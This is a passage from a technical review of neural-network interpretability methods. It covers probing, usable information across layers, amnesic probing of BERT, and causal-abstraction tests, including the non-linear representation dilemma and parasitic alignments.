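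Kim and colleagues also compared the summed score with single-layer probes from an earlier study. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the summed score classified 74.8 per cent of cases correctly, the last-layer probe 51.8 per cent and the first-layer probe 26.1 per cent. On another dataset, Natural Questions, the figures were 55.9, 55.2 and 17.0 per cent. The summed score differs from the probes in method as well as in number of layers, so its advantage may not come from using more layers. The first-layer results are also strange, because if there are only two possible verdicts, reversing the first-layer probe's output on Natural Questions would make it right 83 per cent of the time, more often than the summed score.

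In terms of the families defined earlier, this observer is frozen, with k = 0 and no trainable head, so scores can be negative, and they often were. Without any instruction, averages on one dataset lay between −4 and −5, and one question that the model answered correctly scored −6.8. A layer with a negative score may still contain the information, because training never required the middle layers to suit the output head. A head that could rescale the forecasts might recover what the fixed one misses.

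Adding up the layers also counts the same information more than once. If the same bit is readable at all 32 layers of a model, the sum is 32 bits. The total can still be a useful signal, but it isn't an amount of information. Counting only what is new at each layer would require conditioning on the layers before it, as in conditional probing.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used the same quantity to decide which of a model's answers to trust. They sampled 10 to 50 answers to each question and measured how much the question lowered the log loss of each answer at every layer. They then used the resulting scores in conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. This method uses questions with known answers to choose a cut-off score, so that the set contains an acceptable answer with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires new questions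 to be of the same kind as those used to choose the cut-off.

Their most interesting test broke that requirement by setting the cut-off on one academic subject and applying it to another. Averaged over five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 11.9% of questions had no acceptable answer in their set with the new method, compared with 14.4% with an earlier one. The average set also shrank from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. Both improvements were smaller when the cut-off was set and applied on the same subject.

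Half of the new score is how often the model gave an answer, so this improvement can't be credited to the layers alone. A fairer test would keep that half and compute the other half at the last layer only, instead of across layers. Wang and colleagues claim only that the score ranks answers better in practice, and the formal guarantee is the same as for any other score.

### When the network itself is the readout

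In the simplest frozen observer, the property is the network's own output and the later computation runs unchanged. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied such a case in GRUs, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens and then had to repeat them, so after the last token the state had to contain the whole sequence. Networks with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error, those with 64 units 97 per cent, and larger ones practically all of them. At every size, then, the network's remaining steps could read the tokens from the state.

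Simpler descriptions of how to find the tokens didn't work for networks of every size. Csordás and colleagues first assumed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for the token there. This worked with 512 units or more. Assuming a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens worked with 256 units or more, and about half the time with 128. Both failed completely with 48 and 64 units, where the networks stored every token along the same directions but at a different scale for each position.

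The number 3.7 stores two digits in a similar way. A linear function of it mostly reflects the 3, and a reader has to subtract the 3 first to see the 7 clearly. The small GRUs produced such a code by gradually closing the gates that let new tokens into the state, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. A description based on scale located the right token 83 to 87 per cent of the time in the two smallest networks and 89 to 95 per cent in the others.

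Csordás and colleagues tested each description by using it to replace a token in the state and checking whether the frozen network then repeated the altered sequence. Linear subspaces failed this test in the small networks, but a linear probe might still work there, because it can predict a token from directions that the token shares with others. Even so, a researcher who looked only for separate directions would have missed a form of storage that the network reads almost perfectly.

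### What is missing for current language models

The attentional probe's results come from BERT and related models, and the mask results come from BERT and a small transformer built for one experiment. Only the measure that reads each layer through the output head has results here on newer language models, all of them open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters. None of these studies compares, in bits, free, masked and frozen versions of the same later layers for the same representation.

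The frozen part of that comparison needs little new work, only training the same kind of head at every layer of a model. The masked and free versions require training inside the model, which takes little compute for a single attention head. In Llama-3.1-8B, the K and Q matrices for one head together have about a million of the model's eight billion weights.

Repeating the tree experiment on most current language models would also require a different probe. In BERT, every word can attend to every other word, but in these models a word can't attend to the words after it. In "Dogs bark", the parent of "dogs" is the later word, "bark", so no head in such a model could compute the weight that the attentional probe uses for this link. A matching probe would have to use the later word's attention to the earlier one, whichever is the parent, and determine separately which one is. The figure of 28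 bits for BERT therefore isn't an estimate for these models.

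## Does being readable by later layers show that the network uses the information?

An attention head with suitable weights could read most of a sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's vectors, but none of BERT's own heads computes anything close to that tree. Even if one did, BERT's predictions might not depend on it. Someone who says that a property is "available to the later layers" could therefore be making any of three claims:

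1. The later layers could extract the property if a researcher retrained them.
2. With their present weights, the later layers carry the property forward, and a head can read it from their output.
3. The network's behaviour depends on the property.

A downstream family with free weights tests whether the later layers could extract the property, and one with frozen weights tests whether they carry it forward. To find out whether the network's behaviour depends on the property, a researcher has to change something in the network or its input and see whether the output changes.

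### Three networks with the same representation

Suppose a layer stores two independent fair bits, a and b, each as +1 or −1. The later layers turn them into two numbers, u and v, and the network answers "yes" if v is positive. The property to predict is a, and a head can read both u and v. Here are three ways the later layers might be set:

| u | v | Bits about a, free weights | Bits about a, frozen weights | Does the answer depend on a? |
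|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | 1 | 0 | no |
| a | b | 1 | 1 | no |
| b | a | 1 | 1 | yes |

In the top row, retraining could turn u into a copy of a, but the current weights discard a. In the middle row, the later layers perfectly preserve a, but only in u, which has no effect on the answer.

Su and Zhang use an example like the middle row to prove that a readout can decode a property that the classifier doesn't use. By their definition, a classifier uses M if setting M to a different value changes the distribution of its outputs. This definition applies to the classifier as a whole and doesn't identify the layer or token that supplied M. To show that a network uses a particular representation of M, a researcher has to change that representation.

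### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a certain property was useless, then probed them for it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. They built similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular.

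For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Pairs in which the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
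| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The difference was at most 2.6 percentage points across all four kinds of network. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier training task had produced. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, a probe for tense scored only about 63 per cent, but the score was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

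Training also doesn't push a network to discard a property that never varies, so they added an artificial task in which the useless property did vary. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings contained the letter c later on. A probe detected the c well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, although these performed the main task just as well. Kleinman and colleagues had also found that useless information disappears from a network's last layer only under some training settings.

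These experiments show that networks encode properties they don't need, but not that the networks' answers were independent of those properties. A network trained only on text in the past tense might well answer differently when given text in the present tense.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, found similar surplus information in three newer models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that take both images and text. They showed each model a picture of three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention.

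The models' scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that could change the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the picture. But probes given the scores of more tokens could also recover the sphere's size and material, which weren't in the question. The frozen layers had therefore carried these attributes to the output. Whether the model uses them depends on what counts as behaviour, because an attribute could shift the probabilities of unlikely tokens without changing the one-word answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured only what a probe could decode, so their results don't settle whether the answer depends on these attributes.

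### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that they lose the directions the classifier relied on.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
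4. Send the altered vectors through the rest of BERT and count how often it predicts the right word.

Deleting any directions can do damage, so they also deleted an equal number of random ones. In the main experiment they altered the last layer's vectors, which have 768 entries each. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and was right 94 per cent of the time before any deletion. Apart from the numbers of directions, the figures are percentages:

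| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

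A linear probe predicts where phrases start and end far better than guessing, which scores 59 per cent, yet removing this information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the amounts of damage aren't directly comparable, because removing dependency labels left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, while removing phrase ends left 746.

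The result for phrase boundaries also covers only a small part of the network. Only the step that turns a vector into word scores comes after the last layer, so the test can't detect any use that BERT made of phrase boundaries earlier. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. Removing them from the middle layers lowered it the most.

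When the word was visible, a linear probe predicted its coarse part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Removing this property reduced BERT's performance by far the most at layer 11, where it fell by 41 points. Probe accuracy at each layer therefore wouldn't have shown where BERT depends on part of speech.

The size of these effects is less certain. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with the original method and two more precise ones. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of the vectors with that label. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes everything a linear classifier could use. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each deletion, with the result for the same number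 of random directions in brackets:

| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those two results aren't evidence that BERT uses the information. The more precise methods did show that BERT uses all three properties, but the effect of removing dependency labels fell from about 85 points to 15 or 7. Probe accuracy still didn't predict the effect, since coarse part of speech was the easiest property to read but removing it did the least harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries, so that result rests on the original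 method alone. Random deletion did almost no damage in that test, so the method's imprecision probably doesn't explain the result.

A network can also recover a property after it is removed, because all three methods delete only what a linear classifier can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, a probe on the layers above it scored only 6 to 13 points less than usual. Those layers had rebuilt the property from information the deletion left behind. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem in which later parts of a network can partly compensate for attention heads that a researcher has disabled. If removing a property does no harm, that is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the network doesn't use it.

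Even when removing a property lowers accuracy, the result can be misleading, because other information may have been removed with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels in extra vector entries and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74 per cent. Interchange interventions replace part of a state with its value from another input, so they don't require erasing the property.

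### Readable in more places than BERT uses

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT can't do without information about grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [hidden verb] to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires using the fact that "boy" is singular. They used a linear family to measure V-information about number in each layer, then removed the information about number with the same method as Elazar and colleagues.

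A linear probe could extract nearly all the information about grammatical number from the noun's vector at every layer. It could extract none from the vector at the hidden verb's position at the embedding layer, but nearly all by the middle layers. Removing number from the noun's vector lowered BERT's accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it from the vector at the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. So in the last layers, the probe could still extract number from the noun's vector, but BERT's accuracy on this task no longer depended on it.

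The effect of deleting grammatical number also depended on which directions Lasri and colleagues removed from the vector. Deleting directions that a probe had learned from verbs did no harm at nouns, and vice versa. Because deleting the wrong directions was harmless, the damage from deleting the right ones probably wasn't just a side effect of removing part of the vector. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together reached the maximum V-information, yet deleting its directions had little effect at the verb's position. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't rely on it.

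They also traced how the information reached the verb by blocking attention between words. Preventing the verb's position from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10 lowered performance by only about 10 points. Preventing every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40, with the greatest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reached the verb through other words, and a test of the direct link alone would have missed most of its use.

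All these removal tests were done on BERT. For the newer image-and-text models, there is evidence about what a probe can decode, but no matching removal test.

### Is extractable information an upper limit on use?

Pimentel and colleagues say that the information a component could extract is an upper limit on what it does extract, and they leave the question of how close the two are to future work. Lasri and colleagues similarly call extractability necessary but not sufficient for use, and justify this by the data processing inequality. But that inequality concerns mutual information, so it supports the claim only for an observer with unlimited computing power.

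For a limited observer, the answer depends on the family. Suppose that the information a network extracts means whatever a head can read from the output of its later layers. An observer who can run those layers and that head will do at least as well, provided both start from the same loss without the representation. The limit therefore holds for any such family that contains them, but it can fail for a smaller one:

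- A linear probe gets 0 bits about whether a and b differ, even if the next layer computes exactly this.
- A family that stops too early can miss information that only a later step makes readable, such as a label stored in the length of a state.
- A family with the right layers can still miss a property if its head is linear and the network's next component is not.

Lasri and colleagues used a linear probe, although BERT's later layers aren't linear. This didn't undermine their conclusion, because the probe found nearly all the information about grammatical number, and removing it confirmed that BERT used it. But if the probe had found none, BERT could still have been using that information in some nonlinear form.

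A family with free weights and all the remaining blocks avoids these failures. But in a deep network, its V-information is nearly the same at every layer, so the limit it gives is correct but nearly useless. A narrower family gives a more informative limit, but only for the component it copies.

If use means that behaviour depends on the property, the limit can fail. In the example with u and v, suppose both equal the product ab. Changing a then always changes the answer, but u and v contain no information about a on its own, because b is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An observer with frozen weights therefore scores zero for a, even though every answer depends on it. The dominant colour played the same role as a in the checkerboard networks of Kleinman and colleagues.

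Free weights could still recover a, because the original state contains it. But if an earlier layer had computed ab and stored only that, the state would have no mutual information with a. Even an unlimited observer would then score zero, even though changing a in the input would still change every answer. Conditional information solves this problem, because the state gives an observer who already knows b the full bit about a.

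It is also hard to say how close the limit is, because removal tests measure lost accuracy, while V-information is measured in bits. The difference between the free and frozen scores would be in bits, and would show how much of the extractable information the present weights do not carry forward. However, some of the information they do carry forward may never affect the output.

### Does a representation need a consumer?

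Philosophers also disagree about these distinctions. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information about what has affected them, but the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature. In this usage, a representation can be false but information cannot. The paper also discusses whether a thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it.

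*Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) argues that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. By these criteria, the first layer's a in the example with u and v would count as a representation only in the bottom row of the table, although the layer is identical in all three rows.

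*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies criteria of this kind to a small network whose task is to determine whether pairs of objects are the same. Part of the network carries information about whether one pair matches, and the output depends on that part. If that part has the value for "same" when the objects in the pair differ, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair, which may help explain its wrong answer. The paper cites Daniel Dennett's view that the content of a state depends on its function in the system.

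*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, since the same activations could represent a word's grammatical number during verb agreement and nothing during another task. The paper also leaves out Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own.

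Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation. A representation can be a state that carries information, a state that a system could use, or a state that it does use. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. A rat's brain might hold details of a maze's wall texture that are easy to read but irrelevant to finding food. Whether these details count as a representation would depend on the level.

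They give several reasons for keeping the purely informational level. It lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of hidden states without first settling what a representation is. It also connects a state to what caused it, which an experimenter can measure. But it counts too many things as representations, since a person's heart rate would represent their excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. It also can't identify errors. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach to the wrong side, although their visual system receives just as much information as before.

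This level also has practical uses, because the network's later layers aren't always the reader that matters. Ravichander and colleagues note that a probe can be informative when researchers pass a finished representation on to another system. Fedzechkina and colleagues are concerned with leaks. If a model's output scores contain private details of an image, anyone who can decode the scores can learn those details, whether or not the model uses them to answer. A family limited to the later layers could miss the leak, so the right observer is the most capable reader who might see the scores.

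## Can the same restriction keep tests by intervention from succeeding everywhere?

Researchers use interchange interventions, which replace part of a hidden state with its value from another input, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Unlike a probe, this test checks what the network does with the state. Even so, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it can succeed for practically any algorithm and any network if researchers may re-express the state however they like. Limiting the observer to the network's later layers doesn't solve this on its own, because the later layers already read the state in these tests.

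### Swapping one variable

The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that treats an algorithm as a graph of variables, each depending on earlier ones. The algorithm describes a network if corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

A good language model continues the prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One simple algorithm for this task has a single inner variable v, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name.

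Now take another prompt, "Tom and Ana found a coin, and Tom gave it to", in which the giver is the first person named. If the algorithm runs on the mango prompt but gets its v from the coin prompt, it answers "Kristi". To test whether a network does the same, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Run the network on both prompts and save the state at one layer for each.
2. Apply an alignment map φ, which is an invertible function, to both states.
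3. In the re-expressed mango state, replace the entries reserved for v with the same entries from the coin state.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the mixed vector back into an ordinary state.
5. Run the later layers on that state and check whether the answer is "Kristi".

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs with the right answer. The researcher usually trains φ to raise this accuracy while keeping the network's weights fixed, a method called distributed alignment search.

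The map φ is included because networks rarely use separate neurons for separate variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes a network that computed whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. No set of its neurons matched the algorithm's variables directly, but the variables appeared after a rotation of the state. Most researchers have therefore limited φ to rotations or other linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

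### Why any algorithm fits any network

The theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved removes the limit. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some state from which the later layers clearly prefer that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
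5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm perfectly in every interchange intervention.

The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm with one inner variable. A state is natural if the network produces it for some input. Because different inputs produce different natural states, and there are only countably many, φ can map these states to vectors so that any two differ in every entry. Each entry is then enough to identify the input. After a swap, one entry identifies the coin prompt and the others identify the mango prompt, so the mixed vector contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer.

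No natural state has this mixture of entries, so we can choose which state φ⁻¹ returns for it. We choose one from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. At least one such state exists by the third assumption, and because the network is continuous, all states close enough to it lead to the same answer. There are uncountably many of these, so φ⁻¹ never has to return the same state twice, and φ remains invertible.

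Replacing a prompt's entries with its own is the exception. The state doesn't change, so the network gives its usual answer, which must already be right. The proof needs the fifth assumption for this case.

With 1,000 prompts there are a million ordered pairs, and the two prompts differ in 999,000 of them. For all of these, φ can work like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to be able to produce each answer when given a suitable state.

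The second assumption is the property that makes mutual information equal at every layer. Sutter and colleagues give their own proof that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary and short state vectors may have tokens that are never the most probable, whatever the state. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

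### Random networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see whether training could find one. The simplest used the neurons as they are, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible network, which is nonlinear and always invertible.

Their first network was a small multilayer perceptron with three layers, trained to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, which it did with more than 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, the accuracy of the interventions dropped sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons as separate variables there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The choice of map therefore changed where the network appeared to store its variables.

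They then applied the most complex map to perceptrons with random weights, which cannot do the task, and still reached over 80 per cent. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent if both are equally common.

The second experiment tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on prompts like the one about the mango. The models ranged from 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 and 410 million learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The two smallest models were slightly harder to align after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' states had bunched together in a few directions late in training, which made the information harder for the map to reach.

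They also followed the largest model through training:

| Alignment map | Result for Pythia with 410 million parameters |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | nearly perfect at every stage, including random weights |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | nearly perfect at most stages, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

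The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient, and the linear map followed the model's progress most closely. This is the best evidence in the paper that a limit on φ can separate a network that does the task from one that doesn't. But the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues say the pattern inclines them to think that the variable has a linear form, but that they can't justify this formally.

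Random networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. The proof suggests why the violation matters so little. A network's inability to do the task causes failures only when a prompt is paired with itself, which happens in one pair in a thousand if there are 1,000 prompts.

Alignment failed for one algorithm, which first copies one of the objects and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the perceptron's states do contain the object and that the reversible network was too small to use this information.

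The maps that succeeded also worked on test prompts outside the training set, so they weren't simple lookup tables. But they failed when the test prompts contained only new names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests.

They call the wider problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Every network passes the test if φ may be anything, but a test that requires φ to be linear can miss variables that a network stores in another form, like the tokens that small recurrent networks stored at different scales. They point out that this repeats the unsettled dispute over probe size, and they advise choosing φ case by case. A linear map is reasonable if there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

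### What a downstream family would restrict

The interchange test already uses a frozen downstream family as its reader. It includes all the remaining layers with their trained weights and has no trained head. Masked or free weights would only make the reader more flexible. Random Pythia models pass even though their later layers are fixed, so no stricter choice of reader could have made them fail.

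The freedom comes from the alignment map φ, which reads the two states and then writes a new one for the later layers to process. A probe can only read states. A powerful probe may compute a property that the network never computes, but a powerful alignment map can also use what it computes to make the network output the answer. Model stitching has a milder form of this problem.

A useful restriction would therefore have to apply to φ. The definitions of usable information suggest one restriction for the reading, and the proof suggests another for the writing. Both are inferences that the experiments described so far have not tested.

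The condition on reading is that the variable v must meet the criterion for encoding, measured on natural states:

I_V(R→v | B) > τ

With free weights, this condition would exclude very little, because even a random network could meet it.

With frozen weights, I can't easily predict the result for a random Pythia model. Its later layers were never trained to preserve v, and v depends on whether two names match, which is hard for a linear head to detect. But random layers can make some properties easier to read, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits. The head might also learn combinations of familiar names, as the alignment maps apparently did.

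The condition becomes stricter if the head must read v better from the trained later layers than from the same layers with random weights. A random network should then fail, because it has no systematic advantage over its own control. However, some networks that do use v could also fail, if they discard it before the head reads their output.

The condition on writing is that φ⁻¹ should return only states that are natural or close to natural. The proof violates this condition by design, because its written states come from outside the natural set. This is unavoidable, since 1,000 prompts require 999,000 additional states, all different, and there are only 1,000 natural ones. If the condition held, the swapped part and the rest of the vector could not both identify the whole input.

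A random Pythia model would probably fail here too, because its natural states rarely lead to the right name, so φ would have few useful states available. A researcher would also need a measure of how close a swapped state must be to the natural ones. Too tight a limit would reject legitimate swaps whose combination of names and order does not occur among the prompts.

### Variables that the network stores but doesn't use

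Some false alignments would meet both conditions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that join two unrelated directions in a network's state. One direction separates inputs with different values of a variable, and moving the state along the other changes the output. A map can link the two so that the first appears to control the second.

Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add one neuron, with no outgoing connections, that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. Swapping the value along the combined direction between "the man" and "the woman" can then change "is" to "are", although gender has no effect on verbs in the model.

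A frozen observer would rule out that neuron, because nothing carries its value to the later layers. In real models, though, the later layers can often read the subject's gender, because it is needed to choose between "he" and "she", so a parasitic map can still use it.

An invented example with addition shows how completely such a map can pass. Suppose a state has two entries, the sum s of two numbers and a carry c, which is 1 if the units add up to 10 or more. The later layers output s and pass c along without using it. The hypothesis is that the network adds the tens, the units and the carry separately. Let the map be

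φ(c, s) = (c, s − 10c)

and swap the carry of 21 + 14 for the carry of 27 + 15:

| Step | 21 + 14 | 27 + 15 |
|---|---|---|
| State (c, s) | (0, 35) | (1, 42) |
| After φ | (0, 35) | (1, 32) |
| After the swap | (1, 35) | |
| After φ⁻¹ | (1, 45) | |

The network now outputs 45. The algorithm gives the same answer, because with a carry of 1 the tens digit is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the units digit is still 5. The two also agree for every other pair.

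The map is linear, a head can read the carry from the later layers' output, and the written state is natural, since 27 + 18 produces it. But if c changes from 0 to 1 and s stays at 35, the network still outputs 35, so the stored carry has no influence on the answer. The map produced the effect by adding 10 to the sum itself.

Whether a researcher has changed only the carry, as a stricter test might require, depends on how one divides up the state. In the coordinates that φ provides, the swap changed a single entry, and the purpose of φ was to find the right coordinates. Sutter, Yao and colleagues likewise say it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently inside a network.

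In their experiments, distributed alignment search found parasitic alignments for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a network's behaviour under intervention has to match the algorithm's, but that a match isn't enough, even with linear maps. This weakens the simplest answer to the dilemma, which is to require only that maps be linear.

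### Which maps should count?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and agree that if the class has no limits, any network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They compare this to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. Later philosophers hoped to block those arguments by requiring the system's causes and effects to match the program's, but the theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough.

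Two circuits for comparing pairs illustrate the problem. The first checks each pair and then compares the two results. The second checks the first pair but has no part that checks the second pair, and it computes the final answer directly from all four objects. One can still calculate the second pair's result from the two values this circuit does have, so a suitable map turns it into the first circuit. But to imitate a change to the first pair's result, a researcher has to rewire the second circuit so that its answer depends only on the second pair.

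Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as an implementation, because the map gives a researcher reliable control over the circuit, but they deny that it is a good explanation. An explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child really compares two relations, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace faces. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system stores the algorithm's variables in a form native to how the system works. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task.

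This answer fits the failure on new names, since a map that works only for familiar names predicts little. A test with new names can separate genuine alignments from false ones only if the genuine ones pass. To check that they do, researchers would have to run the test on networks whose algorithms they already know. "Native" still needs a definition. One definition would require the frozen later layers to read the variable from natural states, but the unused carry also meets that requirement.

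Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe the maps in the theorem as strikingly hard to find, and say that reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies one object, but a reversible network did learn a perfect alignment for the random Pythia models.

They report that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a nonlinear form. If that remains true, allowing only linear maps would lose little in such models, though it wouldn't rule out parasitic alignments.

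*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention doesn't show where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables. For that, a researcher also needs an explicit assignment of separate parts of the network to separate variables. Adding this requirement doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the theorem's map provides such an assignment, with one entry for each variable.

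*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an algorithm. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If neither network's states are closer to those of its own variants, the two networks count as equivalent and the score is near 1.

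On a task with names like the one about the mango, the average score between Pythia and GPT-2 models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different components for the task. Among transformers built by hand to detect permutations, those that sorted the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those that counted them.

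Sun and Toneva's method needs no alignment with an algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's. If any map were allowed, any two networks that give every input a different state would match perfectly, because a lookup table could translate between them. The method therefore also depends on a restriction to linear maps, and Sun and Toneva's results show that this restriction can be informative when the right answer is known from other evidence.
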